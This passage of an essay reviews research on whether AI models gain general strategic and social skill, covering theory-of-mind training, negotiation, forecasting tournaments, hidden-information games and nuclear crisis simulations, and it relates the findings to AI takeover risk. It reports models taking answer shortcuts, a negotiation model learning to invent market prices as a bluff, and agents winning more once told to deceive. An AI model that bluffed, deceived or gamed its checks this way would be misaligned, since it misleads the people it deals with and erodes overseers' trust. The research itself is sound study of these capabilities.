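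Two checks suggest that the model had learned shortcuts. First, training did not make it better at listing the characters who knew something, even though the conversations were of the same kind as those it had mastered. Second, after training on puzzles with one, two and three layers of belief, it got 73% of the one-layer puzzles right but 94% of the harder four-layer ones, which it had never practised. Before training, the model did much better on one layer than on four. A program had generated the stories from templates, and longer chains of belief probably made some pattern in them easier to spot.

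The failure might be due to the puzzles rather than the method. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) screened collections of theory-of-mind questions for shortcuts and found that questions about beliefs were especially prone to them. On four collections without shortcuts, reinforcement learning with written-out reasoning generalised better to unfamiliar settings than supervised fine-tuning.

Wu and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They had experts write 800 difficult questions designed so that shortcuts would fail, and used 700 to train models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They rewarded the reasoning as well as the answer. A model scored well if it noticed the social cues in a story, interpreted them, worked out the characters' goals and only then chose a response, without rambling. Separate AI models judged these steps.

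The larger model's average over eight tests rose from 58.8% to 72.7%, slightly above the 70.7% of DeepSeek's far bigger R1. A version rewarded only for correct answers reached 70.0%, so most of the gain came from practice on hard questions. But that version showed signs of taking shortcuts, referring to the answer options early in its reasoning as if it had picked an answer first and found reasons later.

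Scores improved unevenly on the six tests that differed from the training questions. They rose from 62% to 97% on a test of applying beliefs to behaviour, but only from 47% to 51% on one about white lies, and barely moved on one of everyday social common sense. If training had improved a single general social ability, the gains would have been more even. All the tests were also multiple choice, so they are weak evidence of how well a model can hold a conversation with someone who is hiding something.

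Comparing Wu and colleagues' result with Sarangi and Salam's shows that small models can learn social reasoning that carries over to new puzzles, at least when the training questions are good enough. This does little to support premise 4, because if practice on one set of social puzzles often fails to improve performance on another, practice on equations is unlikely to do more.

### Training on negotiation

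Solving puzzles about people is still very different from dealing with them. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a training method called SocialRL to teach a 4-billion-parameter model six tasks in which it negotiated with another agent. They trained a separate copy on each task and tested every copy on all six. The table shows how much each copy's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed from the untrained model's. Brackets mark the result on the task that copy was trained on.

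| Trained on | Dividing items | Dividing supplies | Second-hand sale | Job offer | Meeting time | Marketplace purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing items | (+0.07) | +0.02 | −0.04 | 0.00 | +0.07 | −0.02 |
| Dividing supplies | +0.01 | (+0.03) | −0.01 | −0.02 | +0.03 | −0.01 |
| Second-hand sale | −0.02 | +0.02 | (+0.27) | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.32 |
| Job offer | +0.03 | +0.04 | +0.01 | (+0.12) | +0.07 | −0.01 |
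| Meeting time | +0.02 | 0.00 | −0.15 | −0.17 | (+0.24) | 0.00 |
| Marketplace purchase | −0.03 | −0.01 | +0.18 | −0.11 | −0.03 | (+0.66) |

The only large gains on tasks a copy of the model hadn't practiced were between the second-hand sale and the marketplace purchase, which both consist of haggling over one price. Across the other 28 combinations of practiced and tested tasks, scores fell by about 0.01 on average. Practice at arranging meetings made the model clearly worse at selling and at negotiating a job offer. These results are hard to explain by one general ability, even within negotiation, and are the best evidence that transfer depends on the structure of the task.

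But the pattern is also consistent with narrow sub-skills. In both price tasks, the trained buyer learned to open with a low offer and to stop revealing its limit. The untrained model had revealed its limit in 62% of its opening messages in the marketplace. A low opening offer is useless for choosing a meeting time. Job offers involve several issues at once, so a negotiator has to concede what matters less to get what matters more, and practice at this helped a little on four of the other five tasks. The two explanations may differ mainly in how broad the shared skills are supposed to be.

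The price tasks also show a limit of learning by trial and error. In the second-hand sale, the untrained model so rarely opened with a low offer that reinforcement learning alone couldn't improve its play. Hua and colleagues first had to show it examples. The model also picked up a habit of inventing market prices to support its offers, though nobody had set out to teach it to bluff.

In a further experiment, training the model to imitate negotiations by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 raised its average score on four tasks from 0.454 to 0.500. The score reached 0.546 when the examples also included GPT-5.2's notes on what the other side wanted and how it would respond. Telling the untrained model to write such notes lowered its score to 0.353.

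Trained versions that were better at predicting the other side's next action also negotiated better, while the ability to infer its preferences was barely related to results. This is only a correlation, and a third factor, such as the quality of the examples, may have improved both prediction and bargaining. If better prediction does cause better bargaining, that would be evidence against transfer from mathematics, because predicting how someone will respond to an unwelcome offer is much less like solving a puzzle than working out what they want from a few clues.

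### Why small models may not settle the matter

Huan et al., Liu et al., Wu et al. and Hua et al. all ran their controlled experiments on models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, which are far weaker than frontier models. A weak model may rely on shortcuts because it isn't capable of the real skill.

In *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Sagimbayeva and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to write a short rule before answering a puzzle, for example that if Noor believes the pitcher holds oat milk, she will use it. They then gave these rules to another model, GPT-4o mini. Rules from models with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer lowered its accuracy, while rules from the larger models mostly raised it. The smallest models had improved their own scores, but apparently without learning much that another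 model could use. The puzzles came from the same collections as the training data, so even the larger models' success doesn't show transfer to new kinds of puzzle.

Frontier models may also have social knowledge from pretraining that they don't always apply. Wu and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 74% on the test of applying beliefs to behaviour, and 99% with a prompt that drew attention to the characters' mental states. Training on mathematics might make a large model use what it knows more reliably. If so, it would improve social skill much more in a large model than in a small one, which knows less.

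Experiments on small models can also overstate how much transfer to expect in frontier models. Much of the apparent transfer in a base model may come from learning to write out its reasoning and finish with a usable answer. Frontier models can already do this, so they have less to gain, as suggested by Liu and colleagues' finding that a model already trained to reason gained 1.4 points. But frontier developers train on many more kinds of task than any of these experiments included, and Li and colleagues found that variety increases transfer.

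A direct test would be to train two copies of a large model that already reasons well, one on mathematics and code and the other for just as long on unrelated material, and then give both Hua and colleagues' six negotiation tasks. If reasoning is a general ability, the copy trained on mathematics and code should do better on all six. If the training helps only through sub-skills the tasks share with mathematics and code, that copy should gain most on the job offer, where a negotiator has to search about 10,000 possible agreements, and little on haggling over a price. If skills transfer only between tasks with similar structure, the two copies should do equally well.

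## Forecasting as a test of strategic judgment

Forecasting tournaments can show, at least in part, how well the best AI systems already judge people and politics, which training experiments on small models can't. Someone who estimates the chance that a coalition government will collapse by the end of June has to weigh the motives and alliances of its politicians, much as a strategist would, and the estimate can then be checked against what happened. Benwr's essay also counts prediction among the skills that make up strategy.

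The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, (p − o)², the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). A forecaster's score is the average across all questions, and lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives three events chances of 80%, 30% and 10%, and the first and third happen. The three scores are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.81, which average 0.31. Answering 50% every time would have scored better, at 0.25, because the confident mistake on the third event outweighed the two reasonable forecasts.

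The score also gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate. If an event's real chance is q, a forecaster who says p has an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero only when p equals q, and the second is error that no forecast can reduce.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters on events that haven't happened yet. Each round has 500 questions (Dominus 2026, *The Copier Line*). FRI generates half of them automatically from data such as stock prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. It takes the other half, the market questions, from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. Market questions more often concern one-off events. The human baseline comes from 39 superforecasters who answered a single round in July 2024. Newer models have answered different questions,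 so FRI adjusts the scores for difficulty.

When the Forecasting Research Institute updated the benchmark in October 2025, informed people disagreed widely about when AI would catch up. The statistician Nate Silver had predicted it would take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen had predicted one or two.

*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reports that by January 2026 superforecasters led the best AI systems by 0.017 points. An early version of xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 0.102 (lower is better), which puts the superforecasters at about 0.085. A forecaster who always assigned 68% probability to the outcome that occurred would score about 0.102, and one who always assigned 71% would score about 0.085. A model released a year before the Grok test had scored 0.117, so the remaining gap was about equal to one year of progress. Bastani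 and colleagues extended the trend and projected parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

AI systems probably reached parity with superforecasters a few months early. They matched the superforecasters on the data questions in May 2026, and in July FRI reported that a system from the company Cassi had become the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. Overall, FRI could not statistically distinguish the superforecasters' accuracy from that of systems made by Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind. The p-value for Cassi was 0.41, which means that if its system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. For the other systems, it was between 0.14 and 0.16. These results don't prove that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate,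 but FRI describes them as more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model analyse their reasoning. xAI's much simpler entry averaged eight forecasts from one model with access to search.

### FutureEval

Metaculus runs a more direct comparison, in which professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions in the same weeks. A typical question asks how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter, or whether the US government will have designated Anthropic a supply chain risk by a certain date. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring 2026 comparison, in which ten professionals and the bots shared 99 scored questions. Metaculus hid the professionals' answers from the bots. It also chose a team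 of ten bots by their results on other questions, so that no bot could be selected for being lucky on the shared ones.

For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability for it. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

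| Season | Bot team's average score | Statistically significant lead for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. At −0.26, the probability is about 0.3% lower. The bots made no visible progress against the professionals for a year, then closed nearly all of the gap between mid-2025 and spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for the professionals' lead in the latest season, so the data are consistent with the two teams being equally good. The small improvement since spring could also easily be due to chance.

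Individual professionals still do well against the bots. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. Luck affects rankings of many individuals more than a comparison of two teams, but the drop from nine to four fits the trend in the team scores.

Adding weaker bots to the team made it worse. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, while the ten best scored −0.26. In spring, teams of two to ten bots did better than the top bot alone, but performance fell as weaker bots joined. A bot's quality also depends on its scaffolding, the software that directs the model's research and combines its answers. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, good scaffolding is worth around nine months of progress in the underlying model.

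AI has done even better in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament open to both people and bots. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first, on 20 August 2026. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, but he works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters. He also compares the cup to an exhibition match because it doesn't test people against bots under strict conditions.

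### Old questions as training data

Forecasting also lets developers train a model on a political event that took two years to unfold without waiting two years for feedback, because they can choose an event whose outcome is already known. They take a model whose training data ended before the outcome and give it only the news available when the forecasting question was open. The model reasons its way to a probability several times, and a program scores each attempt with the Brier score. The training algorithm then makes the reasoning behind the better forecasts more likely. Scoring takes a fraction of a second, so even slow events can provide a verifiable reward.

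Turtel and colleagues used a version of this method in 2025, training small models to prefer whichever of their own forecasts had come closer to the truth. This and several later projects brought small open models towards the level of the previous generation of commercial models, but not to the level of the best. The startup Mantic trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with reinforcement learning on resolved questions. The model's score on past Metaculus questions rose from 38.6 to 45.8 (higher is better), about level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Foresight-32B, from the company Lightning Rod, had a Brier score of 0.179 (lower is better) on Metaculus questions held out of its training, while a general model about seven times larger scored 0.211. In July 2026 Lightning Rod described a small forecasting model as near the superforecasters' range on ForecastBench, though this is the company's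 account of its own product.

A single outcome is still a noisy measure of forecasting skill. A forecaster who correctly gives events a 90% chance will score badly on about one in ten of them. But there are thousands of past questions about elections, prices and court cases, and averaging scores across them removes much of the noise.

This is a real weakness in premise 3, the claim that strategic skill is hard to train directly, because it shows that delay alone doesn't prevent training. But replaying old questions only removes the delay from learning to predict, and a model also has to learn to act. Developers can replay these questions only because the forecast had no effect on the event, so the coalition still collapsed in May whatever probability the model gives. If the model were instead advising the prime minister and recommended a different deal from the one actually offered, the archives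 would not show how the coalition partners would have replied.

### How good is the evidence for parity?

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares improving AI systems with a fixed set of human forecasts from July 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the point is fair. *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts, and that research has found teams outperform individuals. FRI acknowledges that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

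FutureEval largely answers this objection. Its professional forecasters are recent competitors who can read one another's forecasts and discuss each question. In July, Good Judgment itself praised Metaculus for keeping its human benchmarks fresh and noted that the professionals had always led by a large margin. In the spring results, which Metaculus published in September, they no longer did.

A reader of FRI's October 2025 update argued that the ForecastBench comparison is unfair to AI because it sets a single model against the median of a group, which is usually more accurate than any one member. That was a reasonable complaint about the early results, but it applies much less to systems like Cassi's, which also combine several forecasts.

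A more serious problem is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price for each market question, as it stood ten days before their forecasts were due. A model can therefore score well by repeating what people think. Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

Dominus found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark did significantly worse than the price they saw, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. Each beat the price when tested alone (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017, respectively), and Dominus argues that these uncorrected tests are fair because others had singled out both before the analysis began.

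The same analysis uses FRI's Brier Index, which is 100 for perfect forecasts and 50 for always answering 50%. Without market prices, FRI's own test models scored a median of 51.5 on market questions. With prices they scored 68.1, but they would have scored about 70.9 by submitting the price itself. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) similarly found that models added almost no information to the price across 25 rounds, and that superforecasters added far more.

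These results count against most AI forecasters, but they don't overturn the finding about the best one. The superforecasters also saw the market prices, and some relied on them. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." A forecast close to the price doesn't prove copying either, since a good forecaster and a good market should often agree. Still, the results show that a high score on these questions is weak evidence of independent judgment unless it is clearly above the score for copying the price.

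The Financial Times tested independence more directly by asking an AI system to forecast the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. In Good Judgment's account, the AI only matched the market and, by its own explanations, had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Superforecasters beat the market in September 2025 by giving a rate cut a 100% chance when traders put it in the low 90s. One decision is weak evidence, and a forecaster who gives 100% forecasts will eventually be badly wrong. But strategists need to know when the consensus is wrong, and the example illustrates that skill.

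Critics also doubt that the questions require much judgment. Half of ForecastBench's questions are about data series, where looking up many numbers quickly helps. FRI agrees that AI may have an advantage there and considers market questions a better test of human-like skill. But Good Judgment notes that some market questions are also about data, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The FutureEval results may show the same pattern. In spring, the bot team did better than the professionals on questions with numerical answers and worse on the other types, although the samples were small.

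De Neufville still thinks AI has worse judgment than people, because it lacks the sense of how things tend to go that people get from living. But he now believes judgment matters less in forecasting than he used to, since people often use it as a substitute for analysis they have no time to do. An AI can do that analysis. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. If he is right, AI's forecasting scores overstate its judgment, but they are also evidence that a strategist could manage with less judgment, at least where the relevant facts are in documents.

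Backtests, which ask a system to "predict" events that have already happened, have a different weakness, because the system may find information published after the forecast date. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, built a system for the investment firm Bridgewater in which several agents research a question separately, a supervisor investigates their disagreements, and a statistical correction makes the final forecast less cautious. On ForecastBench's 2024 questions, it had a Brier score of 0.1076, compared with 0.1451 for the public. The superforecasters had 0.1110, too small a difference from the system's score to show which was better. But the system searched the internet after the events were over, and even a search for analysis of Google's share price can return an article that reveals the later price. After checking 502 search records by hand, Alur and colleagues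 estimated that about 1.65% of search results leaked later information.

That is a low rate, but a system that runs many searches on a question has many chances to find a leak. Leaks can also spoil training on old questions, because a model might learn to find the answer in its sources instead of how to forecast. Leaks can't explain the more recent results, however, because ForecastBench and FutureEval use questions about events that haven't happened yet.

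The remaining difficulty is noise. In spring 2026, the 95% interval for the bot team's score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which implies that scores on single questions had a standard deviation of about 18 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.25 points, Metaculus would need about 1,650 shared questions, or nearly 17 tournaments the size of the spring one. The evidence is good enough to rule out a current human lead as large as the one in 2025, but not to determine which side is slightly ahead.

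### From forecasts to strategy

An AI could be clearly superior at forecasting and still not be a superior strategist. In a forecasting tournament, someone else chooses the question, defines exactly what counts as a yes and sets a closing date. A strategist has to work out which questions matter. A minister may lose office by never wondering whether a trusted ally is negotiating with the opposition, and forecasting benchmarks don't test whether an AI would think to ask that question.

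A strategist also has to predict the effects of possible actions, which takes conditional forecasts ("if we do this, how likely is that?"). *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that AI now equals or beats the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, and puts conditional ones first among the challenges that remain. Conditional forecasts are hard to score because only one of the possible actions is taken. If a party keeps its leader, for example, nobody learns how it would have done with a new one.

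Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a planner, because it may rest on a correlation that is enough to set betting odds but doesn't show what an action would cause. For example, parties often replace their leader when they expect to lose. A forecaster could therefore be right that a party is less likely to win if it changes leader, even though the change would improve its chances.

Tournaments also rarely test forecasting against opponents who adapt, because in most questions nobody reacts to a bot's forecast. A rival general or negotiator may act unpredictably on purpose. Alur and colleagues note that in competitive settings such as financial markets, widespread AI forecasting may make later events harder to predict. Tournament questions also usually resolve within a few months, as those in FutureEval do, so the results are little evidence of skill at making plans that take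 years.

But forecasting is still a valuable part of strategy, and AI makes it faster and cheaper. De Neufville argues that a probability alone is of little use to decision makers, who need to know why something is likely and what would change it. Assembling human forecasters to examine every alternative is usually too slow and expensive, but an AI could examine hundreds. A system that proposes many plans, forecasts the result of each and picks the best is already doing a crude form of strategy.

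A system that picks the plan it rates highest tends to pick one it has overrated. Suppose it rates 100 plans that each have a 50% chance of working, and its estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The top-rated plan will look about 75% likely to succeed, but its real chance will still be 50%. Forecasting tournaments don't expose this problem, because forecasters answer the questions they are given and so don't end up selecting the ones they are most wrong about.

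### What parity does to Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections. Tournament results have not refuted this so far. ForecastBench shows AI at rough parity with superforecasters from 2024, and in FutureEval a team of professionals was still slightly ahead of AI in summer 2026. These results do contradict a stronger prediction, which Narayanan and Kapoor did not make, that AI would stay well behind the best humans for a decade.

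If people and AI are both close to the limit of what anyone can know, the bot team's score should stay near zero however much the models improve. The score barely changed between spring and summer, which is consistent with this explanation, but two seasons of noisy data are too little to tell whether it has levelled off or is rising slowly. The best human forecasters also use AI for research, so AI could keep improving for some time without clearly outperforming them.

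Some evidence suggests that the limit on forecasting accuracy is further off. Alur and colleagues tested their system on 1,610 harder questions from prediction markets about politics, economics and technology. The market's score of 0.1106 beat the AI's 0.1258 (lower is better), but a combination of the two was more accurate than either. Adding a less accurate forecaster therefore removed some of the market's error. This means a consensus of well-informed people can miss things that could be known, but it doesn't show how much more accurate a forecaster could be than the best human teams, who also sometimes beat the market.

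## Games of hidden information, negotiation and crisis simulations

Games have opponents who hide what they know and respond to each move, which forecasting tournaments mostly lack, and games still produce a clear result quickly. How much a win proves depends on the opponent. Beating another model shows only which of the two is better, and a fixed program may be easy to beat. Researchers have to compare AI with people to learn whether it has caught up with them.

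In 2022 Meta's CICERO, which combined a language model with strategic planning, competed successfully against humans at Diplomacy, a board game in which players make private deals and can break them (Li, Ng and colleagues, *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, 2025). But Meta built CICERO for that one game, while newer tests mostly use general-purpose models.

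### Game Arena

Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle run Game Arena, where AI models play one another. In February 2026 they added Werewolf and poker alongside chess because real decisions are rarely made with the complete information that chess players have, as Kelly explains in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026). In Werewolf, players argue in ordinary language about which of them are secretly werewolves, then vote to expel someone. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places at launch. By 2 April OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was first, narrowly ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to Doroshenko's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

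*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, November 2026) ranks 39 models on 147,015 matches across ten games, including poker and bargaining but not Werewolf. In the bargaining game, two models divide books, hats and basketballs. Each is given only its own valuation of the items, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. A poker match lasts 100 hands, and the models replay the same deals from swapped seats so that luck largely cancels out.

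The ranking uses Elo ratings, in which a lead of d points gives a model an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 424, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 361, Claude Fable 5.2 with 356 and GPT-6 Astra with 313. Carbon should therefore beat Argon about 59% of the time and OpenAI's older GPT-5.2, rated 177, about 81%.

This is weaker evidence about strategy than it may seem. Half of the ten games, including chess and checkers, have no hidden information, and every game counts equally. The poker results cover only 28 of the models and stop on 8 October. The ranking includes no human players. Carbon's chess rating of 1,648 doesn't mean it plays like a human club player, because the scale sets the weakest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, at zero and can't be compared with human ratings.

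The matches do show that a model can be better than a rival at open games but worse at hidden-information games. In an earlier version of the ranking, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same overall rating, 247 and 243. Opus won every board-game matchup between them except chess, while Sol won at bargaining and took 118 of their 200 poker matches. Effort may be part of the cause, because each model produced roughly two to three times as much reasoning per turn as its rival in the games it won.

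There is no such split at the top of the latest ranking. Fifteen researchers rated how much each game demands six kinds of skill, including planning, spatial reasoning and social reasoning, and Carbon was at or near the top on all six. This measure only compares models with one another, so it can't reveal a social weakness they all share.

### A comparison with people

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people at a simplified version of the board game Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories, and each has a secret objective of conquering two particular regions. They see only the territories they hold or border. Players can negotiate in private and promise one another troops or peace, but no rule makes them keep their word. Being able to negotiate raised AI agents' win rate from 12.3% to 22.2%.

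Forty student and faculty volunteers at the University of California, Berkeley played 82 games, each against three AI opponents from a pool of six models, ranging from GPT-4.1 Mini to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The humans won 41.5% of the games, whereas four equally good players would win 25% each. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6% from the same starting positions in games with only AI players. The difference could easily be chance, because with 82 games the humans' true win rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 52%. Gemini and the humans were therefore about equally good at beating AI models, but these results don't show how well Gemini would do against only human opponents.

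People bargained harder than Gemini, accepting the first offer in 56% of negotiations, compared with 80% for Gemini. Gemini also promised to send troops about eight times as often per deal, and it kept 78% of its agreements, while people kept 65%. When O'Neill and colleagues told the AI agents to demand more for themselves, the agents' win rate rose from 22.2% to 30.9%, and telling them to deceive when necessary raised it to 32.7%. Much of the agents' weakness therefore came from a habit of being accommodating, which developers deliberately train into assistants. This habit is poor protection against a takeover because an AI could lose it without becoming more capable.

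The volunteers were not professional negotiators, and each played at most six games. The models are also out of date. On Game Arena's ratings, Gemini 4 Carbon should beat Gemini 3.1 Pro about 76% of the time, so the best late-2026 models might well do better than these volunteers, though nobody appears to have tested this.

### From observation to belief to action

A good player turns observations into a belief about what is hidden, then turns that belief into an action, and a lost game doesn't show which step failed. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) looked for the point of failure inside three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. They trained simple statistical probes to read hidden facts, such as the opponent's card, from a model's internal activity just before it moved, and treated the result as the model's "internal belief".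 The models played against fixed strategies in the simplest games, and against other AI agents in a poker variant and a game of hidden identities.

In one of the simplest games, the opponent followed one of two known strategies, and the model had to work out which. For example, if one type of opponent plays A in 80% of rounds and the other in 40%, each A should double the odds that the opponent is the first type, and each B should cut them to a third, whether in round 1 or round 10. The models' internal beliefs followed this rule fairly well at first. By round 10, their updates were too small, and the correlation between those updates and the correct ones had fallen to less than half its starting value. A negotiator with this fault would form a sound first impression of a rival but be slow to revise it.

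The models also made poor use of what they had worked out. In about 95% of the simplest games, a model would have earned more by playing the best reply to its own internal belief than it did by its actual play. Llama 3.1 70B closed only 34% of the gap between random and perfect play, and acting on its beliefs would have closed nearly all the rest. One trivial cause was that the models often gave the right action a probability above 90% when it was labeled A but a much lower one when it was labeled B.

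These models are small by late-2026 standards, and the prompt for the simplest games asked for only a single letter, so the models could not write out their reasoning. Sobotka and colleagues also tested OpenAI's newer GPT-5.4 mini, whose gap between belief and action largely closed in games with two possible actions but reopened in games with three. The fault seems to shrink as models improve, though a real negotiator has far more than three options.

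### Werewolves who voted for their own defeat

*Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) describes a strategic failure by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in a version of Werewolf with a third side. The added side is a Jester, who wins only if the others vote to expel them, in which case everyone else loses. A suspicious-looking player might therefore be a werewolf or a Jester acting like one. The two werewolves know each other, so they can tell that a suspicious player who isn't their partner may well be the Jester, and they should steer the vote elsewhere. GPT-4.1 played every role, and its werewolves voted the Jester out on the first day in 60–70% of games, losing immediately.

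Across 60 games with GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, the Jester won 55%, the villagers 37% and the werewolves 8%. In 11 control games without a Jester, the villagers won every time, so GPT-4.1's werewolves would probably have lost even without the new role. Adding a Jester to the same setup cut the villagers' win rate to 35%, so the role mostly hurt them. They had been winning by expelling whoever looked most suspicious, which stopped working once the Jester was trying to look suspicious.

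No one seems to have repeated Mittal's experiment with late-2026 models, but some of these models have played a related game with equally awkward incentives. Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, ran 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower, in which a good team must find and execute a hidden Demon before the Demon kills them off. Copies of one model played the good team and copies of another played the evil team. The best model, GPT-6 Astra (released by OpenAI in September), scored about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6 (released by Anthropic in February), which implies an expected win rate of about 92% against it.

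In one game, Claude Opus 5.5 played the evil team and Opus 4.6 the good team. One good player was the Saint, whose execution would make the evil team win. The good players had correctly identified the Demon, but an evil player had a secret power to become the new Demon if the first one died. This player joined the calls to execute the Demon and added that if the game continued afterwards, the Saint must have been lying and should be executed next. The Saint accepted, expecting the Demon's death to end the game. Opus 5.5 had predicted how the other players would interpret an event, which is at least as demanding as what Mittal's werewolves failed to do.

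This much progress in seven months is hard to reconcile with the idea that social deception improves slowly. However, the progress was measured against other models, and teammates that are copies of one another may coordinate unusually easily. Patel also reports that the models showed limits in long-horizon strategy in these games.

### A nuclear crisis, turn by turn

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises, playing against another model or a copy of themselves. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced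 a choice with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and only the side whose choice was replaced knew it was an accident.

The table gives each model's wins against the other two.

| Model | No deadline | Deadline | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 8 of 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 12 |

Some of the play was skilful. When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, which built trust. Once the crisis turned nuclear, Claude usually went further than it had announced.

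One game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini is an example of a strategic failure. Payne scored actions on a scale hidden from the models, on which nuclear threats start at 125, nuclear use starts at 450 and all-out nuclear war scores 1,000. GPT-5.2 was in a weak military position with a deadline approaching, and for most of the game it had announced stronger actions than it took. On turn 17 it announced nuclear posturing (175) and carried it out. On turn 18 it announced a much stronger step (350) but took a non-nuclear one (80).

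Gemini then had to forecast GPT-5.2's move on turn 19. It noted a "consistent pattern" of gaps between GPT-5.2's words and actions, and predicted an all-out conventional effort because it expected its 95% nuclear superiority to deter GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 instead chose an expanded nuclear campaign (725). The accident rule turned this into all-out nuclear war, and Gemini lost the game.

Gemini had read the record correctly, but it treated restraint as a fixed trait of its opponent when the opponent's incentives had changed. A leader who will lose everything at the deadline has little reason to hold back just before it, so 18 turns of caution were poor evidence about the next turn. Gemini also seems to have planned for the most likely outcome when a less likely one would be far worse. In another game, it wrote that the same habit of "crying wolf" might hide a real strike, then predicted only a threat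 and lost in the same way.

Payne thinks GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for restraint. That is possible, but the reasoning he quotes from the final turn is about limiting Gemini's freedom of action before time ran out, and doesn't mention reputation. A cautious model that was only reacting to the deadline would have looked much the same to Gemini.

The sample is also small. If deadlines made no difference to GPT-5.2, a contrast as large as 0 wins in 4 games and 6 in 8 would arise about 6% of the time. Deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effects of the two. The results on concessions were more consistent, as no model ever chose any of the eight options for making one, however badly it was losing. The simulation had no human players, so it is unclear how unusual this is. Payne cites an earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in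 which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. There seem to be no results from Payne's simulation for late-2026 models.

### Noticing that there is a game

In each of these tests, the prompt tells the model that it is in a contest. At work, people often have to notice for themselves that they are in one. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) gave 16 models 223 professional cases, each containing a strategic problem, with no hint that there was one. The models worked from documents such as contracts, emails and financial data, and had no live opponent.

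In one case, a company receives a takeover offer that expires in 48 hours and forbids it to talk to other buyers for 60 days. In Maloo's view, these terms suggest that the buyer thinks the company is worth more than the offer and wants to stop the company from finding out. An answer that overlooks this central problem scores zero, however well it does the obvious calculation of estimating the company's future cash flows and comparing the result with the price.

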